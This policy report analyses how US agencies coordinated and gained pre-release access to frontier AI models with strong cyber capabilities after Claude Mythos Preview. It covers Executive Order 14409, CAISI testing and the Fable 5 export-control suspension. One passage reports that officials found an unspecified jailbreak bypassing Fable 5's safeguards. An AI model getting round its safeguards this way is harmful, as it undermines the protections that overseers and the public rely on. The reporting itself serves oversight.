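CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) is more favourable, and credits ONCD with aligning federal agencies more closely on strategy. However, CSC 2.0 continues the work of the commission that proposed the office, so it has some stake in the result, and its assessment covers the year before Mythos Preview. There is also a reasonable argument for limiting the office's authority. Cabinet secretaries answer to Congress for their departments, and a White House adviser who could overrule them would make it harder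 to tell who was responsible for a failure. Coordination by persuasion works tolerably for a strategy that takes years to carry out, but less well for a decision that has to be made over a weekend.

### Treasury as partner and regulator

Federal policy gives each critical sector a lead department, and Treasury leads for the financial sector. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection passes on threat information, encourages basic protections and coordinates responses to incidents. The office cannot fine banks, and it depends on firms to disclose their weaknesses voluntarily.

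Treasury also has regulators that can punish firms for such weaknesses. Its bureaus include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which questioned lenders after the November outages, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects reports of suspicious payments. Another Treasury office administers sanctions, which the administration has used against companies that provide services to ransomware gangs. The secretary can approve sanctions, but the law bars him from blocking the Comptroller's rules or intervening in cases before the Comptroller, such as enforcement actions against a bank.

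A bank with a serious flaw may therefore hesitate to ask Treasury for help, in case an examiner finds out. CSC 2.0 found that weaker liability protections had already strained trust between the government and infrastructure owners. But having regulators also helps Treasury, because a bank's chief executive is more likely to take a call from it than from a department that can only offer advice.

Treasury works with the other regulators and with firms through several standing bodies:

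- The Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee brings federal and state financial regulators together under Treasury's chairmanship to share information about threats and coordinate their response.
- The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council is the industry's counterpart, made up of firms and trade associations.
- The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center is a non-profit through which firms exchange warnings, often faster than they would through government.
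- The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs, looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. It can recommend stricter standards, but the individual regulators have to adopt them.

The Federal Reserve is independent of Treasury. It supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, runs its own payment systems and can lend to sound banks that are short of cash. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises most other state banks. Both regulators and the Comptroller can inspect a bank's defences, order it to correct unsafe practices and examine some of the services it buys from technology companies. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, banks must report a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. The rule covers incidents that have caused actual harm, so a bank that learns a new model could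 break its software, but has suffered no intrusion, does not have to report this.

The executive order gave Treasury responsibilities well beyond finance. Its clearinghouse covers software in every sector and works through voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Treasury has no regulatory authority over water utilities or software makers. Horizon writes that the department had been only lightly involved in AI policy six months earlier, and in June there was little public information about which of its offices would do the work.

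### What the National Economic Council can add

Bill Clinton created the National Economic Council (NEC) by executive order in 1993 to coordinate economic policy and advice to the president, and to check that departments carry out the president's decisions. It is a small White House staff led by an adviser who needs no Senate confirmation. Executive Order 14409 does not name the NEC, the Federal Reserve or the Director of National Intelligence, but its clause on coordination "with other agencies, as appropriate" leaves room to bring others into the work on frontier models.

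The National Economic Council (NEC) could contribute most by estimating the costs of a false alarm and of a missed jump in AI cyber capabilities. The security agencies can judge how likely an attack is, but they are not well equipped to estimate what a day without card payments would cost, or whether closing hospital systems for a weekend would do more damage than leaving a flaw open until Monday. The NEC can ask Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Council of Economic Advisers, which does the White House's economic forecasting, for estimates based on the same assumptions. These estimates would be rough, but they would make disagreements easier to see.

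The council can also convene departments and companies, and it can present the president with options for resolving a dispute. That would be useful if, say, CISA wanted to warn the public immediately and Treasury feared the warning would cause a bank run. The council's neutrality would depend on the issue, because the 1993 order made the Treasury secretary a member and kept him as the government's senior economic official.

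The NEC cannot make CISA issue a directive, tell the NSA which models to designate or compel a bank to patch. It has no authority over the Federal Reserve, no funds for repairs and no network of its own to monitor. Like ONCD, it gets its influence from the president, but its legal basis is weaker because it was created by an executive order that any president can revoke.

### A procedure that starts with an incident

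The United States does have a procedure for deciding who leads in a cyber emergency. Obama set it out in Presidential Policy Directive 41, in July 2016. It separates the federal response into three lines of work and gives each a lead agency:

- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, investigates the attackers and tries to disrupt them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims to limit the damage, repair their systems and find others at risk.
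- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles what the government knows about the threat.

A Cyber Response Group in the National Security Council system handles policy. For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that runs the joint response and can include companies. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Agencies grade incidents from 0 to 5, and those at level 3 or above count as significant.

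The directive probably still applies, since such directives continue from one president to the next unless somebody revokes or replaces them. The public record does not settle the matter, because a president can replace one without publishing the new version. Executive Order 14409 does not revoke it. The first Trump administration used the directive in December 2020, when the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed a coordination group after hackers had reached federal agencies through SolarWinds software. CISA was still building on it in December 2024, when it published a draft update of the national response plan. Parts of the directive are dated. It put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge of the Cyber Response Group, and that post ended in 2018, although the directive allowed for an equivalent successor.

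The procedure starts from an incident because it was designed for intrusions. The FBI needs a crime to investigate, CISA needs a victim to help, and intelligence analysts need an adversary to study. When a developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended systems, there may be no crime, victim or known adversary. Every organisation that runs the affected software is a possible victim, but none has asked for help.

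The directive's definition of a cyber incident also covers events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, and it can include a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. Officials could stretch it to cover a large batch of newly found flaws, and they are always free to meet early. A model's general skill at finding flaws fits the definition less easily because it isn't tied to a particular system. The directive doesn't require anyone to convene the group when a model's test score rises.

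In 2021, the ONCD statute also made the national cyber director responsible for leading coordination of the federal response to cyberattacks of significant consequence, and it required planning and exercises beforehand. The statute did not close this gap, because the response still begins with an attack.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body with a wider remit, and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI and does not imply that the AI exceeds people at everything. Agencies have had to use the term in many official documents since 29 September.

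The most direct public statement of the Force's mandate is Trump's Truth Social post, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes at length. He tasked the Force with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country's lead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It will also deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The named members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

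The Force's first product is to be a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. It is due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the count starts from the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the Force is expected to examine how AI-related hacks and other incidents get reported, and how the government could respond better "using existing authorities". A social media post cannot give officials new legal powers, but members can use the powers of their own offices, and Clayton can speak for the president to the extent that Trump backs him.

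Reports differ on who belongs to the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has no part in the project. If CISA remains excluded, the group reviewing how AI incidents are reported to the government will lack the agency that helps most of the victims.

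Clayton approaches the problem as an intelligence director. NSPM-11, a companion memorandum that Trump signed three days after Executive Order 14409, made the DNI the lead on gathering and analysing intelligence about foreign AI. It also directed the DNI's office and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Clayton's new job as White House AI czar is much broader. It includes leading domestic technology and economic policy discussions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which overlaps with the work of the science office and the NEC.

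The Force and ONCD also overlap. ONCD coordinates cyber policy under a statute, while the Force coordinates AI policy on the president's instruction, and a model that breaks into computers falls under both. Trump did not say in his post which of them should prevail. This matters little for now because Clayton, who chairs the Force, has also been acting national cyber director since late November, while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits Senate confirmation. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) first reported his acting role in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. According to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, a White House official said that Clayton had already worked closely with ONCD, the NSC, the NSA and Treasury as the Force's chair.

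Once the Senate confirms a director, two people will hold these jobs again, but the director's office may have changed by then. On 25 November the White House announced that its cyber policy and operations teams would move under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council, a parallel body for domestic threats. IANS's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026) reports that ONCD will be part of the new structure and that the announcement gave no completion date. The president can rearrange his staff as he likes, but only Congress can repeal the law that makes the national cyber director his principal adviser on cyber policy. If the director's advice starts to reach the president through the national security adviser, the director will keep the title but lose the closeness to the president that Costello and Montgomery argued the job depends on.

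## How did Washington respond to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, eight weeks before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In between, officials relied mostly on briefings, phone calls and meetings, which needed no special legal authority. Much of the public information about those weeks comes from anonymous sources, so the table shows the evidence for each step.

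| Date (2026) | Who acted | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its own staff | Company decision | Company document |
| Late February and March | Anthropic briefs senior officials | None needed | Company confirms briefings; dates from unnamed officials |
| About a week before 7 April | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question technology chiefs | None needed | Press report |
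| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts access | Company decision | On the record |
| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs | No order reported | Unnamed sources; a White House official later discussed it on television |
| 17 April | White House officials meet Anthropic's chief executive | None needed | Statements from both sides |
| Late April to 20 May | ONCD discusses a draft order with AI companies | Its coordinating role | Unnamed sources |
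| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing | The president's own | On the record, but accounts of the reasons differ |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order | The president's own | Published text |

### What Anthropic told officials

Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, according to its system card. According to Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, Bessent, Vance and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, received their first confidential briefings between late February and March. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* (2026) also reports that officials knew of the model in February. Both accounts retell one Politico article that relied mainly on two unnamed White House officials, so they do not corroborate each other.

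Anthropic has confirmed the briefings but has not said when they took place. Co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that "absolutely, we talked to them about Mythos", according to Cyber Daily. In Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an unnamed company official said that Anthropic told senior officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities before anyone outside the company received it, and that its discussions included CISA and CAISI. Many partner companies had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If both statements are right, the briefings began in March at the latest.

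Some officials acted on the notice they had. On a call about a week before the announcement, Vance and Bessent asked the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

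When Anthropic announced the model, it said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms of access allow only cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws before other developers' models could find them.

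The White House's account of the restriction differed slightly from Anthropic's. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that the government was taking every step it could, and gave the example of Anthropic agreeing to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic's system card attributes the decision to the company's own findings about the model's cyber skills. Officials may have encouraged the restriction in private, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. The government had no formal way to evaluate a model before release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI*.

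### The meeting with the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, met the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was an Anthropic launch partner. Officials arranged the meeting at short notice, and many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering.

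The purpose was to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos Preview and similar models and were protecting their systems. No report mentions an order. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence also signalled that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's earlier clashes with Anthropic.

The first accounts of Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank CEOs relied on unnamed sources, including two in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* (2026). The Treasury did not respond to Bloomberg, and the Fed declined to comment. But Hassett did not dispute the meeting when he answered a question about it on television. Bessent later told the Senate that he had convened AI executives and the leaders of the largest banks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*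 (2026). It is therefore well established that the meeting took place, but not what the participants said to each other.

Bessent's interest came from warnings he had received about the Federal Reserve's payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. The account relies on unnamed sources and was not published until 26 June, but it fits what Bessent had said in public. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* reports that when a Fox interviewer asked him in early May whether Americans needed to worry about AI breaking into their bank accounts, he replied, "You should".

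### How the Pentagon dispute affected access

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Earlier that year, it had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes", and then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and required military contractors to remove its software from their work for the armed forces. In the week of the announcement, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the designation for the time being.

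Civilian agencies received contradictory signals. They could legally do business with Anthropic while the case continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). But the White House had ordered all federal agencies to phase out the company's tools, Nextgov reports. When agencies asked whether they could use Mythos Preview, the Office of Management and Budget replied by email that it was looking into it. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some officials phasing out Anthropic's models while others worked to expand access to them.

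The dispute had also reached the top of the White House, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met administration officials on 17 April. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Anthropic also described it positively, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

Four days later, agencies still had uneven access. The NSA was using the model even though it is part of the Pentagon, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA had been briefed but had no access, citing unnamed sources, and that the Treasury was still negotiating. Cairncross was among the officials seeking broader access for civilian agencies. UK AISI published its first test results that month, so a foreign government had tested the model before CISA could use it.

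The NSA's access to the model is evidence against the Pentagon dispute as the reason for CISA's exclusion. CISA itself had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director had just told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

The dispute did make officials wary. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that several people declined to discuss the model because of the pending litigation. One administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. Agencies also had to spend time on permissions for a tool that dozens of private organisations were already using. The Treasury and the Department of Energy, which looks after the power grid, could have used the model to find out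 which companies and local governments were exposed.

### Bessent and Cairncross

Cairncross appeared to be in charge at first. By mid-April the Wall Street Journal had reported that he was leading the response, and on 15 April he said publicly that Trump would sign more cyber orders "relatively soon", according to *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming 'soon'* (Capelouto, 2026). From late April his office met OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to discuss the draft. Its lawyers asked the companies' representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), another retelling of the Politico article.

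*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent doubted whether Cairncross was moving fast enough to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for what. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. These accounts all come from unnamed people. On the record, a White House spokesperson said that the president's team, including both men, was "working closely together".

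The complaint about speed is therefore hard to separate from the complaint about territory. ONCD's talks with the companies began about three weeks after the announcement, which gives Bessent's criticism some support. But Cairncross also had to find a text that several camps could accept. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions, partly to keep new models away from China, while others wanted hardly any rules. Politico's sources placed Bessent and Wiles between these camps, in favour of a voluntary early look at new models. One official described Cairncross as "stuck in the middle", trying to satisfy industry while protecting the government. Frazier, however, finds the reported hesitancy hard to reconcile with Cairncross's support, during his confirmation, for "robust information exchange" between government and companies.

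Public statements added to the confusion. Hassett compared reviewing new models to approving a drug, and Wiles and Sacks then played down the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Preparations for Trump's summit in China also took up officials' time in mid-May.

Accounts also conflict on how the draft moved through the government. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating its language. But one of Politico's sources said the draft never went through the interagency process, in which departments formally review a text. Both can be true if some offices negotiated informally. A formal review would have given every department a set point at which to object, though it would not have bound the president. The order that Trump eventually signed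 still showed signs of rivalry over which agencies would lead, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.

Cairncross lost his job in November. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, credits him with helping to lead the response to Mythos Preview and with implementing the June order. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump supported it because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post.

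### Why Trump called off the signing

On 20 May, company executives read paper copies of the draft in two sessions near the White House, and all seemed to agree with it, according to Startmag. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

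Trump told reporters that day that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

Unnamed sources say that David Sacks changed Trump's mind about signing the order. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March, reportedly called the president on the morning of the planned signing, although one official said Sacks had earlier supported the plan. The call surprised and displeased Bessent and Wiles, according to *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports another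 explanation from some sources, that several chief executives could not attend.

Scheduling may have played a part, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the text. Sacks probably intervened, since Axios, Politico and the Wall Street Journal all report that he did, although their sources may overlap. He did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Sacks no longer held the post from which he had run AI policy, and the decision to stop the signing was Trump's alone.

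According to one second-hand account, negotiations went "back to square one" after the holiday weekend that followed, and officials considered dropping the early look at new models. A few days later, Trump signed an order that kept it. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

Accounts differ on what changed between the draft order and the signed one. Bessent told the Senate on 3 June that the only change was cutting the deadline for setting up the vulnerability clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. But SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period for early government access also fell, from up to 90 days to up to 30. Axios had reported a 90-day access period on the day of the postponement, so Bessent seems to have left out a change that mattered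 to developers. Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down" and said he had seen a draft "stronger than strictly voluntary". He may have seen an earlier version than the one that leaked.

### The arguments over speed

Sacks reportedly argued to Trump that AI companies were already working with the government before releasing models, as Anthropic had done, and that an order might slow American developers when they were only narrowly ahead of China. He also reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

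Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that it had drawbacks. A company that takes part releases its model later than a rival that doesn't. CAISI might also struggle with the workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute counted six model releases in one three-month period. If officials help choose which organisations get early access, those left out may be less prepared for an attack. A technology industry source told Axios it was unclear why the Treasury was involved and what expertise it had.

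Anthropic's conduct partly supports Sacks's first argument, since the company briefed officials and restricted the model without an order. But it did so by choice, and CISA's lack of access showed how uneven an informal arrangement could be. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still seek access through private channels, on terms that varied from case to case. After a serious attack, they argue, officials would write new rules under pressure and probably go too far.

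The argument for a fast response began with how easy attacks could become. Michael Hsu, acting comptroller of the currency until 2025, warned that Mythos would make it "very, very easy" for criminals to strike, Stanford University (2026) reports. When Mythos was announced, 99% of the vulnerabilities it had discovered were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily.

Defenders also had little time before other models caught up. Fortune (2026) reported that Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within "a few months", and Chinese models with downloadable weights to follow a year to a year and a half after that. His forecast for other companies was cautious, because GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April score in UK AISI's tests by May.

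Defenders made progress without the order. By the day Trump signed it, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Speed therefore mattered most for steps such as getting the model to CISA, which would have done little harm if the alarm had proved false. It was more reasonable to spend some weeks on the rules for reviewing future models, because they could affect every leading developer for years.

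### Where the time went

Noticing the jump took the government little time, because Anthropic told it. Senior officials knew about the model some weeks before the public did.

Verification does not seem to have delayed the order either. British results were public in April, and CAISI was reportedly testing the model that month. The official's complaint about "fear tactics" shows that some doubts remained, but the reported arguments in May were mostly about which office should lead and how much to ask of developers.

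Deciding took the most time, although some decisions were quick. Bessent and Powell could warn the banks on the day of the announcement because, unlike the order, a warning did not require a text that the rest of the government had accepted. Startmag dates a first draft of the order, with more emphasis on cybersecurity, to February, so it took more than three months to be signed. The cancelled ceremony accounts for only 12 days of that. Most of the delay came earlier, while officials and companies negotiated, and there is little public evidence about that period.

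Agencies had 30 days from the signing to set up the clearinghouse and 60 days to create the benchmark for covered models. On 2 June neither was ready, and early access to new models still depended on what each developer chose to offer.

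## How does the US government get access to a model before release?

Congress has not required AI developers by law to show the government a model before releasing it, so officials have to ask. When Mythos Preview appeared, they could already ask through voluntary testing agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Executive Order 14409 added a scheme in which the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

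### CAISI's testing agreements

Developers that sign agreements with CAISI let its staff test their new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. In May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reports. CAISI can tell these companies what it finds but cannot make them fix a problem or postpone a launch.

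The centre does this work with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio, *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

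The White House has drawn CAISI closer. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right while the centre's reports remain unpublished.

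### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark is a process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after the required consultations, whether a model has exceeded it.

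Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that will receive the model early to strengthen their defences. An unreleased model is valuable and easy to copy, so the government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use.

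In the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) correctly reports. Many summaries misstate this. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), for example, describes a review of up to 30 days "before release", which most readers would take to mean public release.

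If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March, the government's access under the order could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead of the partner release, access could begin on 13 February, only 16 days before the partners received the model. The order therefore allows the government earlier access than the common summary suggests, and the public may receive the model more than 30 days after the government does.

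The table follows a model from the developer's first inquiry to general release.

| Stage | Timing in the order | Who decides | Does the government need the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks whether a model is covered | Any time during development | Developer | Yes |
| Agencies assess the model against the benchmark | No limit | The agencies | Yes, if they need access to the unreleased model |
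| NSA's director designates the model | No limit | NSA's director, after consultation | No |
| Government gets access to the covered model | Up to 30 days before planned release to trusted partners | Developer | Yes |
| Choice of trusted partners | No limit | Developer and government together | Yes |
| Trusted partners use the model | No minimum or maximum | Developer | Yes |
| General release | No set date | Developer | Yes, if officials want a delay |

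The government controls only the designation stage, and designation alone does not oblige the developer to do anything. The order provides for access to models that are already covered, but not for the access officials would need to decide whether a model is covered. For that decision, the developer would have to hand the model over earlier or supply its own test results. Earlier handover could give the government access for more than 30 days in total.

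The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although the choice has commercial and security consequences. A bank with early access to a covered model can look for flaws in its systems before criminals have the same tool, an advantage over rival banks left off the list.

### What section 3(c) rules out

The order's clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance, Section 3(c), covers developing, publishing, releasing and distributing a model, so a developer can ignore the framework without breaking any rule in the order.

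The clause limits only how people may interpret section 3, so agencies keep their powers under other laws. A developer could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order anyway, because he would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. If that is right, section 3(c) mostly restates the law, and the pressure agencies can put on developers depends on the statutes they already have. The Commerce Department used one of those statutes ten days after Trump signed the order.

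### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards that limited some cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users, such as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department issued the directive under export control law. Export controls can apply inside the country because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export.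 The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, as officials had reportedly found ways to bypass a model's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that recalling models on this basis would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Verdict, *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign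 nationals*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check.

In the weeks before launch, Anthropic also tested Fable 5's safeguards with US government agencies, UK AISI and private security companies. Either those testers missed the bypass or officials later took it more seriously. Despite this early access, the government still made a hurried decision three days after release.

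The department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). It did not use section 3 to impose or lift them. The framework did not yet exist, and that section gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

### A limited release at the government's request

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and they asked it to begin with a limited release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported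 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

It is unclear how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation, whereas RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says the government had vetted them. OpenAI complied but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

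This resembled the last stages of section 3, in that trusted partners got access first and the public later. But the framework was still five weeks from completion, so the companies and officials were improvising. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its main product for an unknown length of time, so its consent is weaker evidence that the arrangement was voluntary.

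### The framework since 1 August

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the official argued that being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials presented the final text to invited companies at a meeting on 4 August.

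What outsiders know of the contents comes mainly from unnamed people briefed on that meeting, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited the same day:

- A covered frontier model is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
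- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office runs it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

This definition is looser than the order's, which calls for a measured threshold of cyber capability. The reported wording would cover almost any leading closed model that worried officials. One person told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A precise threshold may exist in classified form, but the reporting does not establish this.

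The exclusion of open models is a larger limitation. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A Chinese developer has little reason to seek Washington's goodwill, and it can't stage a model's release once it has published the weights. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, so the framework can delay the spread of a capability by only about that long.

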